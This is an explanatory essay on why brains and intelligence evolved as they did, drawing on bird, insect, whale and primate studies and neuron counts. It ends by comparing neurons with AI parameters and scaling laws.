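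Evidence from many more species supports the link with parental care, including the findings of Song and colleagues on newborn size. Van Schaik and colleagues describe a study of 1,176 bird species in which brain size evolved together with how long parents provide for their young. Helpless chicks that their parents feed grow up to have larger brains than chicks that feed themselves, even though the self-feeders hatch with better-developed brains. Among mammals, species in which fathers or other helpers carry or feed the young tend to have larger brains. In most mammals the brain has nearly finished growing by weaning, so parents supply the energy for almost all of its growth.

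In the bird study, group size and most of the other usual factors thought to explain large brains had almost no effect on brain size after controlling for parental provisioning. This could mean that many birds would benefit from a larger brain but only some can raise chicks that have one. It could also just mean that provisioning is easier to measure than the mental demands of a bird's life.

Parental care can therefore start a feedback loop. Care lets a species support larger brains, and animals with larger brains are better parents. In a species that abandons its eggs, the bootstrapping problem makes this loop hard to start. This would leave intelligence very unevenly spread across species even if it were easy to build. AI developers don't have the bootstrapping problem, since, as Shulman notes, the cost of training rises almost in proportion to the computing power used.

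### Why are humans not more intelligent?

Compared with other apes, humans live long, look after their children for many years and eat well. Patel asked Shulman why, if intelligence is so useful, evolution did not make all humans as clever as the cleverest ones. Shulman answered with a rough estimate of the disadvantages and benefits that a brain twice the size would have had.

In humans, brain size correlates with scores on intelligence tests at about 0.25 to 0.3, and the standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average. Shulman counts a doubling of brain size as about eight standard deviations. Multiplying by 0.25 gives a gain of two standard deviations in ability, or 30 IQ points. If total energy use stayed the same, the doubling would raise the brain's share of the body's energy from 20% to about 40%, leaving a quarter less for the rest of the body. If people ate more instead,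 they would need a fifth more energy at rest, and the brain would use a third of the total.

The correlation is well supported, though its exact size is not settled. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, a preregistered study, puts it at 0.276. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives that study's sample as 18,426 people and lists other estimates from 0.24 to 0.39. The highest came from healthy adults who took better tests. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites a large study that found only 0.19. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from more than 26,000 people because earlier meta-analyses had disagreed so much. Shulman's calculation gives a gain of about 23 IQ points if the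 correlation is 0.19 and about 47 if it is 0.39.

A much bigger problem is that the estimate goes far beyond the data. Nearly everyone's brain size is within three standard deviations of the average, but doubling the average would take about eight, or ten if each standard deviation is 10% of the average. If brain size follows a normal distribution, fewer than one person in a trillion would be even eight standard deviations above the average. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear over that distance.

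A correlation also doesn't show how much ability extra brain tissue would add. Yudkowsky notes that good childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could improve both brain size and test scores. And species differ in much more than brain size. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, so the same method would put chimpanzees only about two standard deviations below the average person, which is absurd. We therefore can't use the estimate to infer what evolution could have achieved by enlarging and reorganising the brain at the same time.

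The brain's energy needs are a more useful explanation for small changes in brain size, which are what selection mostly acts on. A brain 10% larger than average would need about 2% more of the body's resting energy, or some 30 kilocalories a day, and is associated with about four extra IQ points. That would be well worth it for people with plenty of food, but Shulman argues that the benefits and drawbacks were close to equal for most of history. Infectious disease killed a large proportion of people, and more of them during famines, so energy used by the immune system saved lives directly. People who needed less food were also more likely to survive a famine. Shulman gives no figures for these effects, so his argument shows only that the drawbacks could have balanced the benefits.

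The size of the birth canal is another possible limit, but Yudkowsky doubts that humans have reached it. Some people have unusually large heads, and their mothers survived childbirth. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than modern humans. The birth canal could rule out a brain three times as large, but it doesn't obviously rule out a slightly larger one.

Nor does a brain have to be larger to be better. John von Neumann was far more productive than the average scientist of his time, and Yudkowsky notes that he did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size. So why did selection not spread whatever made von Neumann exceptional? Part of the answer may be harmful mutations. Every generation brings new ones, and selection removes them faster the more they reduce fitness. In the standard model of population genetics, a harmful variant settles at a frequency of roughly

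*mutation rate ÷ loss of fitness in carriers*

A variant that lowers fitness by 0.01% will be about a hundred times as common as one that lowers it by 1%, if both arise equally often. If malaria killed many people and being slightly less clever only slightly reduced how many children they had, selection would have removed mutations that weaken resistance to malaria much faster than mutations that slightly impair the brain. Human brains would then contain many small defects that evolution could have removed but that persisted because they barely lowered fitness. Shulman adds that selection for other traits, such as the ability to digest milk, can spread harmful variants that lie nearby on the same chromosome.

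### What insects lose when they learn better

Researchers can test these trade-offs directly in insects, but humans breed too slowly. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* reviews a decade of experiments on fruit flies, many from his own laboratory. In one, flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Three hours later, the researchers offered both again without the quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs then laid on the fruit that had not been bitter, and they switched which fruit was bitter from one generation to the next. Flies that remembered which fruit to avoid therefore left more offspring.

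The flies showed no detectable learning on this test at the start, but they clearly did after about two dozen generations. They had also become better at a different task, avoiding a smell that had been paired with violent shaking. Kawecki had considered two reasons why flies might not learn better in nature. They might lack the genetic variation to improve, or the harms of improving might outweigh the benefits. The experiment largely rules out the first reason, at least for simple learning.

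The researchers also measured the drawbacks of better learning. They put eggs from either selected or unselected flies in vials with eggs from a white-eyed strain and too little food for all the larvae. Unselected flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but flies selected for learning only about 55% in theirs. With plenty of food, the selected flies were as likely to reach adulthood as the unselected flies and grew just as fast.

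Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that the flies selected for learning also had lifespans 15% shorter on average. Conversely, flies from populations selected for long life did almost 40% worse on a learning test when young. In a separate experiment, flies that had evolved to grow on poor food learned less well as adults. Selection in both directions would be unlikely to give matching results without a real trade-off. Kawecki doubts that the shorter lifespan matters much in the wild, because few flies live long enough to age; losing the competition for food as a larva is much more serious.

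In two experiments, learning ability did not trade off against resistance to parasitoids, insects whose young develop inside other insects and kill them. Better learning evidently weakens some traits but not others, and Yudkowsky's example of the immune system won't hold in every species.

*What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) found almost no cost to improved learning in a tiny parasitoid wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. The researchers selected for wasps that quickly learned to link a colour with finding a host. After ten generations, the wasps' score on a memory test had risen from 23 to 34, where zero means no learning and 100 is perfect. Their brains were no larger. They may have died slightly sooner than unselected wasps, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The improvement was still there in generation 36, although the researchers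 had selected for it only occasionally since generation ten.

Better learning may have had disadvantages that the test conditions hid. The wasps in the lifespan test always had water and honey, and the flies' disadvantage was also greatest when food was short. But if learning had almost no disadvantages for these wasps, then large disadvantages can't explain why wild wasps had not evolved more of it, and the benefit must have been small as well. Either way, both insects could have become better learners within a few dozen generations, and neither had done so in nature. This is good evidence that selection often leaves easy improvements unused. It is much weaker evidence about language or abstract reasoning, which breeding experiments on flies have not produced.

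### Why don't whales have much bigger brains?

Whales are the best counterexample to the idea that brains stay small because larger ones need more energy and a longer childhood. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a sperm whale's brain can weigh 9.2 kg, about seven times as much as a human's. If whale brain tissue used as much energy per kilogram as human brain tissue, that brain would use about 100 watts. By the usual rule for how mammals' energy use rises with size, a 40-tonne whale uses about 10,000 watts at rest, so doubling its brain would raise its resting energy use by only about 1%. Large whales also live for decades and raise one calf at a time, so a longer childhood should be a relatively small disadvantage for them.

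Whales fit a pattern found across mammals. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, show that the relationship between brain and body size curves on a logarithmic graph, so the largest mammals have smaller brains than the traditional straight line would predict. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* notes that the same is true of birds. The curve does not explain why selection stops enlarging the brain when energy is so plentiful.

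Shulman replies that whales have no hands. A primate that works out how to use a stick can get termites with it, but a whale could do little with the same idea. Without tools, a whale has fewer ways to benefit from a larger brain. This probably explains why whales have no technology, but a lack of hands can't be the only obstacle, because elephants can grip with their trunks and have no technology either.

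A broader reply is that more intelligence would do little to improve a whale's fitness in any way. An adult sperm whale has few predators, and a cleverer one might not catch many more squid. Some support comes from lifespans. In many mammals, larger-brained species live longer, but Song and van Schaik note that this pattern is missing in whales and dolphins, perhaps because of the particular dangers of life at sea. If extra brain tissue adds almost no fitness, even a 1% burden would outweigh the benefit.

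This reply reconciles the equilibrium argument with whales' brain size, but it would work equally well for any brain size, because we can always assume a benefit large enough to balance the drawbacks. The argument needs independent evidence of how much whales would gain from being more intelligent, and so far there is little.

Extra brain tissue might not have made whales any cleverer, which is a more worrying possibility for anyone who expects larger AI systems to be more capable. One possible reason is that nerve signals have further to travel in a larger brain. The resulting delays could reduce the value of a larger brain, but it is hard to see why they would cancel it completely, because distance grows much more slowly than volume. A sperm whale's brain is only about twice as wide as a human's, and doubling its volume would add about a quarter to its width. A brain can also keep regions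 that exchange a lot of information close together.

Weight may also be a misleading way to compare these brains, because a gram of whale brain contains far fewer neurons than a gram of human brain.

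## How does intelligence scale with neurons across species?

Biologists have tried at least four measures to explain why some species are cleverer than others: brain mass, brain mass relative to body size, the number of neurons in the whole brain, and the number in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain. Each measure ranks some species incorrectly.

Brain mass predicts intelligence fairly well among close relatives but very poorly between groups. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, 2024) reviews evidence that species with larger brains tend to have more cognitive skills within primates, within whales and dolphins, and within birds. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) notes that cows and horses have brains four or five times as large as a macaque's, yet macaques behave much more flexibly. Similarly, a capybara, which is a rodent, has a 75-gram brain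 and a capuchin monkey only a 52-gram one, but the capuchin can do far more. These judgements come from watching the animals rather than testing them, though few people would dispute them. Brain mass also ranks elephants and the largest whales above humans.

The encephalisation quotient (EQ) corrects for body size by dividing an animal's actual brain mass by the mass expected for an animal of its weight. In the psychologist Harry Jerison's version, the expected brain mass is about 0.12 times the two-thirds power of body mass, with both masses in grams. A 65 kg person should then have a brain of about 194 g, so a real brain of 1,400 g gives an EQ of about 7, the highest of any mammal.

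The human EQ depends heavily on which animals are used to calculate expected brain size. Compared with monkeys and apes alone, humans have an EQ of a little over 3. Compared with the mixture of primates that Herculano-Houzel's team studied, the human brain is within about 10% of its expected size. She suggests that gorillas and orangutans have unusually large bodies, not that humans have unusually large brains. Capuchins also have a far higher EQ than gorillas, although gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Even if a high EQ means that an animal has brain tissue left over after running its body, a small brain may not have much left over.

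In birds, relative brain size predicts intelligence better than absolute brain size. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that birds with large brains for their body size invent new behaviours and use tools more often, while absolute brain size shows no such relationship. Ostriches, emus and turkeys have large brains because they have large bodies, but they rarely invent new behaviours.

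### Counting neurons by dissolving brains

Until 2009 nobody had directly estimated how many neurons a whole human brain contains. Textbooks gave 100 billion, plus ten times as many glia (the brain's supporting cells), but when Herculano-Houzel asked senior neuroscientists where the figures came from, none could name a source. In stereology, the usual method, researchers cut a brain into thin slices, count the cells in small samples of them and scale up. This is slow, and it is easy to get wrong in a large brain where some regions are much denser than others.

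Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent got rid of the unevenness by turning the brain into a uniform liquid. They grind preserved tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They then stain the DNA, shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. Each cell has one nucleus, so multiplying up to the full volume gives the number of cells. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons then shows what fraction of the cells are neurons. Herculano-Houzel said in an interview that a small brain takes a few hours and a human-sized one about a month (Muehlhauser (2014), *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*). The method's main drawback is that it destroys all information about how the neurons were connected.

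The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cortex and 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

Counts from other species showed that brains follow different scaling rules in different groups:

*rodents: brain mass is proportional to (number of neurons)<sup>1.55</sup>*

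*primates: brain mass is proportional to (number of neurons)<sup>1.06</sup>*

Ten times as many neurons makes a rodent's brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate's only about 11 times. As rodent brains gain neurons, the neurons get larger, including the branches that connect them, while in primates the average neuron stays about the same size. This is why a capuchin has 3.7 billion neurons and a capybara, whose brain is larger, has 1.6 billion.

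How heavy would a rodent's brain have to be to hold 86 billion neurons? Starting from the capybara,

*75 g × (86 ÷ 1.6)<sup>1.55</sup> ≈ 36 kg*

Herculano-Houzel's own calculation gives 35 kg, several times the mass of the largest known brain. Starting from the capuchin instead,

*52 g × (86 ÷ 3.7)<sup>1.056</sup> ≈ 1.4 kg*

which is about what a human brain weighs.

The 35 kg figure extrapolates from a rule based on small rodents to a brain nearly 500 times as heavy as a capybara's. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower exponent of 1.29 for non-primate mammals overall. By that rule, 86 billion neurons would need a brain of only 6 to 8 kg, which some whales have. The evidence for a primate advantage is much stronger in the cortex. The non-primate exponent there is 1.58, so a cortex with 16 billion neurons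 would weigh about 20 kg, compared with 1.2 kg for the human cortex.

Changes to these rules seem to be rare. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compiled neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, and found only four major increases in the number of neurons for a given body size in more than 300 million years: in the first birds, the first mammals, primates, and a group of land birds that includes parrots, songbirds, owls and hawks. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same weight. A 90 kg Nile crocodile has about half as many neurons as a goldcrest, a 4.5 g songbird.

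### Which neurons matter?

An elephant's brain has more neurons than a human's, so total neuron count cannot explain why elephants are not cleverer than people. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, although Herculano-Houzel had predicted that there would be fewer than in a human brain. Of these neurons, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, perhaps because an elephant has to control a very heavy and very precise trunk. The cortex had only about a third as many neurons as a human's.

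She concluded that cognitive ability depends mainly on the number of neurons in the cortex, provided the cerebellum has enough neurons to support them. This is plausible, and other researchers had already proposed cortical neurons as a measure. But her first prediction had failed, and she then chose the brain region that gives the right answer for elephants, so elephants are much weaker evidence for the theory.

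| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.4 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Owl monkey | 16 g | 1.5 billion | 0.4 billion |

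Cortical neuron count gives the most sensible ranking of the four measures. Humans come first, then gorillas and orangutans with 8 to 9 billion, chimpanzees with 6 to 7 billion, and elephants. Baboons, with 2.9 billion, are close to minke whales. But the ranking also has oddities, such as putting gorillas above chimpanzees, which use tools in the wild far more than gorillas do.

Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals but have a comparable region called the pallium. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that complex circuits in the two groups probably arose independently. The Scientist's *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* gives counts of 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons in parrots and 136 million to 2.17 billion in songbirds, the group that includes crows. For the same brain mass, these birds have about twice as many neurons as monkeys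 and four times as many as rodents. *Bird brains* attributes the dense packing to flight, which favours light brains with small neurons.

Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum and songbirds have 0.98, while mammals have 0.26. A macaw with as many neurons as a monkey will therefore usually have more of them in the pallium, the forebrain region thought to matter for intelligence.

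#### Do dolphins have more cortical neurons than people?

Large dolphins could refute the theory. An earlier stereology study estimated that the pilot whale, a large dolphin, has more than 37 billion cortical neurons, over twice the human number. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* also reports that pilot whales and killer whales have more neurons than humans.

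Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the earlier method on the minke whale, a small baleen whale that the method had estimated to have 12.8 billion cortical neurons. They took the right half of one animal's brain from an Icelandic whaling ship, cut its cortex into 148 blocks, dissolved each block to count its neurons, and doubled the total. They found 3.2 billion neurons, close to the 3.4 billion they expected for a non-primate cortex of that size.

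They think the older study sampled too little. It used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. They estimate that each sampling frame contained less than one neuron on average. The two studies roughly agreed about the other cells, which are much more numerous and so harder to miss. This makes the low count for the minke whale fairly convincing, even though it comes from a single animal.

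The numbers for dolphins are less certain because they were calculated from brain mass, not counted. The formula gives a killer whale 4.7 billion cortical neurons and a pilot whale 3.0 billion. It would give the largest sperm whale brains about 6 billion, fewer than a chimpanzee has. If that is right, whales don't have a much larger cortical network, so they are not evidence that an animal can have one without being much cleverer.

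Neuron counts also leave out differences between neurons. The minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter and less branched input fibres than a giraffe's. The whale's neurons also all contain a protein involved in producing heat, so they may use some of their energy to keep the brain warm in cold water.

### Giving many species the same test

To find out which brain measure predicts ability, researchers need to give different animals the same problem. In the best-known attempt, MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks described in *The comparative science of "self-control"*. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal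 had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, and the size of a species' social groups predicted it poorly.

The relationship may hold only in monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates* points out that MacLean's team found a significant correlation with brain size in that group (*p* < 0.01) but not in other mammals (*p* = 0.71). Monkeys and apes were also the only group to score above chance on the task with the moved food. But the analysis of that task included only three bird species, too few to conclude much about birds.

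In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, ravens and chimpanzees both succeeded every time on the cylinder task, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large. Jackdaws beat bonobos and gorillas, whose brains are 70 to 94 times as large. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens also did about as well as great apes on a broader set of physical and social problems. Brain mass can't explain these results, but the birds' densely packed neurons might.

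Parrots are a problem for that explanation. They have about as many neurons as crows of similar brain size and do well on other difficult tests, but in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* they succeeded on only 45% of cylinder trials, compared with 96% for crows. Either the number of neurons doesn't predict this kind of self-control or the task is a poor measure of it. Both possibilities also weaken the evidence from crows, since it comes from the same task.

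In carnivores, relative brain size was a better predictor of problem-solving. Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave zoo animals from 39 species a latched food box. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, species with larger brains for their body size opened it more often, though species with larger absolute brain volumes also tended to do better.

Very few of these studies used neuron counts. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, know of only one that combined real counts with statistics that account for how closely the species are related. In that study, both the absolute and the relative number of neurons helped predict how often wild birds invent new ways of feeding. Evidence within species is mixed. Guppies bred for large brains have more neurons and learn better, but mice with more neurons don't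 seem to be any cleverer.

Caspar and colleagues also found that neuron counts depend on body size much more than supporters of the measure had suggested. Body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neurons across mammals and about 90% across primates. A large animal may need many of these neurons to run its body, so part of the apparent link between neurons and intelligence could come from body size. Caspar and colleagues had earlier argued that whales have more cortical neurons than humans but are no more intelligent, and they withdrew that argument after the minke whale count.

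#### Is there one scale of animal intelligence?

All of this assumes that we can rank species on a single scale. In people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, which is why IQ is useful. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* notes that no comparable test of general ability works across species. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* rejects the idea that primates with large brains are uniformly more intelligent than other mammals. A chickadee that remembers where it hid thousands of seeds may do badly on the transparent cylinder test, and it isn't obvious how to weigh one result against the other.

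The objection seems strongest for distantly related species that live very differently. Within primates, abilities are correlated to some extent. Species that use tools more often in the wild also tend to learn more from each other and do better in laboratory tests. So a rough ranking of primates makes sense, but putting a number on how much more intelligent a gorilla is than a baboon probably doesn't.

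AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tried to get around the shortage of tests by asking people to judge behaviour. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know whether one brain layout works much better than another. It chose two pairs of animals with similar numbers of neurons in the whole brain:

| | Primate | Bird |
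|---|---|---|
| About 3 billion neurons | Squirrel monkey | Blue-and-yellow macaw |
| About 1.5 billion neurons | Owl monkey | Grey parrot |

The researchers collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild. Where possible, they removed details that would identify the animals as birds or primates. They then asked 77 people recruited online and a panel of six to rate how cognitively complex the behaviour was. Overall, participants rated the two animals with more neurons above the two with fewer, and they did not consistently rate either birds or primates higher. According to AI Impacts' *Primates vs birds*, a large lead for primates would have suggested that a brain needs an unusually good design as well as enough neurons.

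Among the online participants, however, nearly all of the advantage of having more neurons came from tool use. The larger-brained animals scored more than 3.5 points higher in that category, while no difference in any other category exceeded 1.5. With tool use excluded, the online ratings showed no significant difference between the two monkeys or between the two parrots. The researchers had found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, but few people have studied these animals in the wild, and grey parrots do use tools in captivity.

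Matching the animals by neurons in the whole brain may also have been the wrong comparison. A grey parrot probably has about twice as many forebrain neurons as an owl monkey, so if forebrain neurons are what matter, the parrot should have been rated clearly higher. The panel of six did rate it higher in most categories, but the online participants did so only on social behaviour. The survey is mild evidence against a large primate advantage, but it covered only four kinds of animal and used untrained judges, so we can't infer much from it about how neuron count affects intelligence.

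### Is the human brain just a larger primate brain?

Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. A generic primate brain of 1.5 kg should have 93 billion neurons, and the human brain has 86 billion. The human cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons, and that share of neurons is typical for a mammal. Shulman also sees the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms.

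The disagreement matters for AI because the two views suggest different ways for one system to overtake others. If intelligence depends mostly on size, developers could expect large gains from building bigger versions of their current systems, whereas if it depends mostly on algorithms, a few good ideas might produce a large jump on the same hardware.

Humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that size, but this doesn't show whether human neurons are wired differently, because a count of nuclei would be the same however the neurons were wired. Herculano-Houzel allows that particular arrangements of neurons may contribute to human thought. Her rule also doesn't explain why humans seem so far ahead of other primates. She estimates that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, yet only humans developed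 science.

She suggests that ability may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, or that it may jump once a brain passes some threshold. Either is possible, but so far the main evidence for a jump is the human case that it is supposed to explain. Better algorithms would also explain that case. So would cumulative culture, because humans, unlike gorillas, learn from discoveries that others have passed on and added to over thousands of years.

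The equilibrium argument gives some support to Yudkowsky, since a better algorithm would make each extra neuron more useful and so favour larger brains. But richer food would also favour larger brains, so we can't conclude from brain growth alone that the algorithms improved.

Anatomists used to attribute human intelligence to an enlarged prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats early estimates that it makes up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) covers a later count by Herculano-Houzel's group, which found that the prefrontal share of neurons had not increased in human evolution. Even with a constant share, humans would have far more prefrontal neurons than any other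 ape.

*Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features* (Jorstad, Song and colleagues, 2023) measured which genes are active in individual cells from one region of cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. The species had largely the same types of cell, and only a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity unique to humans. This counts against the idea that the human brain required many new parts. But a small change in how neurons connect or learn could make a large difference to what they compute, so the finding is less of a problem for Yudkowsky than it may seem.

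Some genes found only in humans affect the size of the brain. Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020) added one of them, *ARHGAP11B*, to marmoset fetuses, which then grew a larger and more folded cortex. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* presented an older hypothesis linking the growth of primate brains to the number of copies of one protein segment. Other genes affect the connections between neurons. In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021) gave mice the human gene *SRGAP2C*. Neurons in the mice's cortex received more connections, and the mice got better at learning a task that relied on touch.

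Evolution changed both the number of neurons and how they connect, and the two changes are hard to separate even in principle. As a brain grows, its regions move further apart, and *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* describes how this can force the brain to reorganise into more separate modules. The neuron counts are strong evidence that size was a large part of the change, but they don't support the claim that a chimpanzee's brain with three times as many neurons would think like a human's.

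### Comparing neurons with the parameters of AI models

AI developers can study the effect of size much more cleanly, because they can train the same kind of model at many sizes and change one thing at a time. They measure the result as loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The formulas that relate loss to size are known as scaling laws. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one to more than 400 models:

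*loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N<sup>0.34</sup> + 411 ÷ D<sup>0.28</sup>*

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is not perfectly predictable.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times as many parameters with the same text would lower it to 1.89, a drop of a little over 2%. Increasing both tenfold would lower it to 1.81. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found mistakes in the original fit, but the corrected formula also gives a drop of just over 2% for ten times the parameters alone.

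The closest thing in a brain to a model's parameter is a synapse, the junction between two neurons, rather than a neuron. Synapses and parameters both set how strongly one unit affects another, and both change with learning. The human brain probably has 100 trillion synapses or more, over a thousand for each neuron. But a synapse's effect also depends on timing and on its recent activity, and it can keep changing for life, whereas a model's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. Herculano-Houzel said in 2014 that how synapse counts compare across species was still a large open question. A brain with ten times as many neurons as another could therefore have ten times as many synapses, or considerably more or fewer.

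Many large AI models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. Two models with the same total number of parameters can therefore do very different amounts of calculation, just as two brains with the same number of neurons can have very different numbers in the cortex if one, like the elephant's, has most of its neurons in the cerebellum.

Species that differ in neuron count also differ in other ways. Song and van Schaik found that primates with larger brains start breeding later, which gives them longer to learn before they have young. Primate species also differ in diet, body, senses and social life. A comparison of a baboon with a gorilla therefore varies the equivalents of *N* and *D* together, along with those of the architecture and the subject matter of the training text. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it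 reason for longer before it answers, and a parameter count doesn't measure that.

Scaling results for animals and AI are also in different units. A scaling law predicts loss, and even in AI it is hard to know in advance which new abilities a 2% lower loss will bring. For animals, there is no agreed measure of intelligence to predict. The threefold increases in neurons from baboon to gorilla and from gorilla to human are consistent with steady gains, accelerating gains or a threshold, depending on how one scores the animals. A developer can better predict the effect of ten times the parameters by training several smaller models of the same design and extrapolating from them than by comparing species.

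## Does the rarity of human-level intelligence show that it is hard to design?

Several groups of animals separately evolved brains with many neurons and the abilities that tend to go with them, but only humans developed science. The step from those abilities to science may be very hard for evolution, and perhaps for engineers too, or humans may simply have been the first to take it.

The most capable animals are scattered across the family tree:

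| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Example of what some of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | About 6 million years ago | Make tools and learn from each other |
| Capuchin monkeys | More than 36 million years ago | Crack nuts with stones |
| Elephants, whales and dolphins | About 100 million years ago | Elephants can recognise themselves in mirrors |
| Crows and parrots | About 300 million years ago | Crows make hooked tools from twigs |
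| Octopuses and cuttlefish | At least 560 million years ago | Octopuses carry shells to use later as shelters |

Of these cases, octopuses are the most distantly related to humans. Shulman and Bostrom describe the common ancestor of octopuses and humans as a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, which was also an ancestor of earthworms. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do.

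In one experiment, a crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to pull a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube, although nobody had trained her to do this. Wild crows of her species make hooks from plants, so she may have been adapting an old habit to a new material. Cuttlefish have shown self-control by passing up food they could eat now to get better food later.

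Intelligence varies widely even within these groups. The nautilus, a distant relative of the octopus, has a simple ring-shaped brain. Elephant relatives that lived about 35 million years ago had brains only a fifth the size expected for a mammal of their weight. Large-brained, social animals that use tools seem to have evolved at least eight times, nearly always within the last 100 million years. For more than 400 million years before that, no animal in the fossil record seems to have come close to matching them.

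### What did clever animals inherit from a common ancestor?

Eight origins are good evidence that intelligence evolves easily only if they were independent. If a common ancestor already had the crucial parts, those parts may have evolved just once, through a great deal of luck, and all eight lineages may have built on them.

Birds and mammals are the best-studied case. The pallium, which in mammals includes the cortex, contains similar circuits in both groups, although birds lack a layered cortex. Because of that difference, anatomists a century ago took much of birds' behaviour to be reflex, according to Quanta Magazine. In the circuits, one type of neuron receives information from the senses, another combines it, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Did birds and mammals inherit this circuit from their last common ancestor, about 320 million years ago, or did each evolve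 its own?

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) compared the order in which the circuit's parts appear during development in chicks, mice and geckos. To find the order in chicks, they gave embryos at three stages of development a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which marks the neurons that form at that time.

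In the main bird circuit, the neurons that receive sensory information form first, while in mice other neurons form before them. The bird circuit also grows from a different part of the embryonic pallium, which in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas that process smell. Geckos have one circuit that forms in the mouse's order and another that forms in the chick's. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately.

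That conclusion relies on the assumption that inherited circuits keep developing in the same way. Some biologists count cells as inherited if they have the same pattern of gene activity, wherever they formed in the embryo. But Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared gene activity and found that it differed between chicks and mice in most excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire.

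The inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, were much more alike. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, likewise found that birds share most of their inhibitory neuron types with other groups. Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on both studies, told the research centre Achucarro that most excitatory neurons had evolved in new and different ways in each species.

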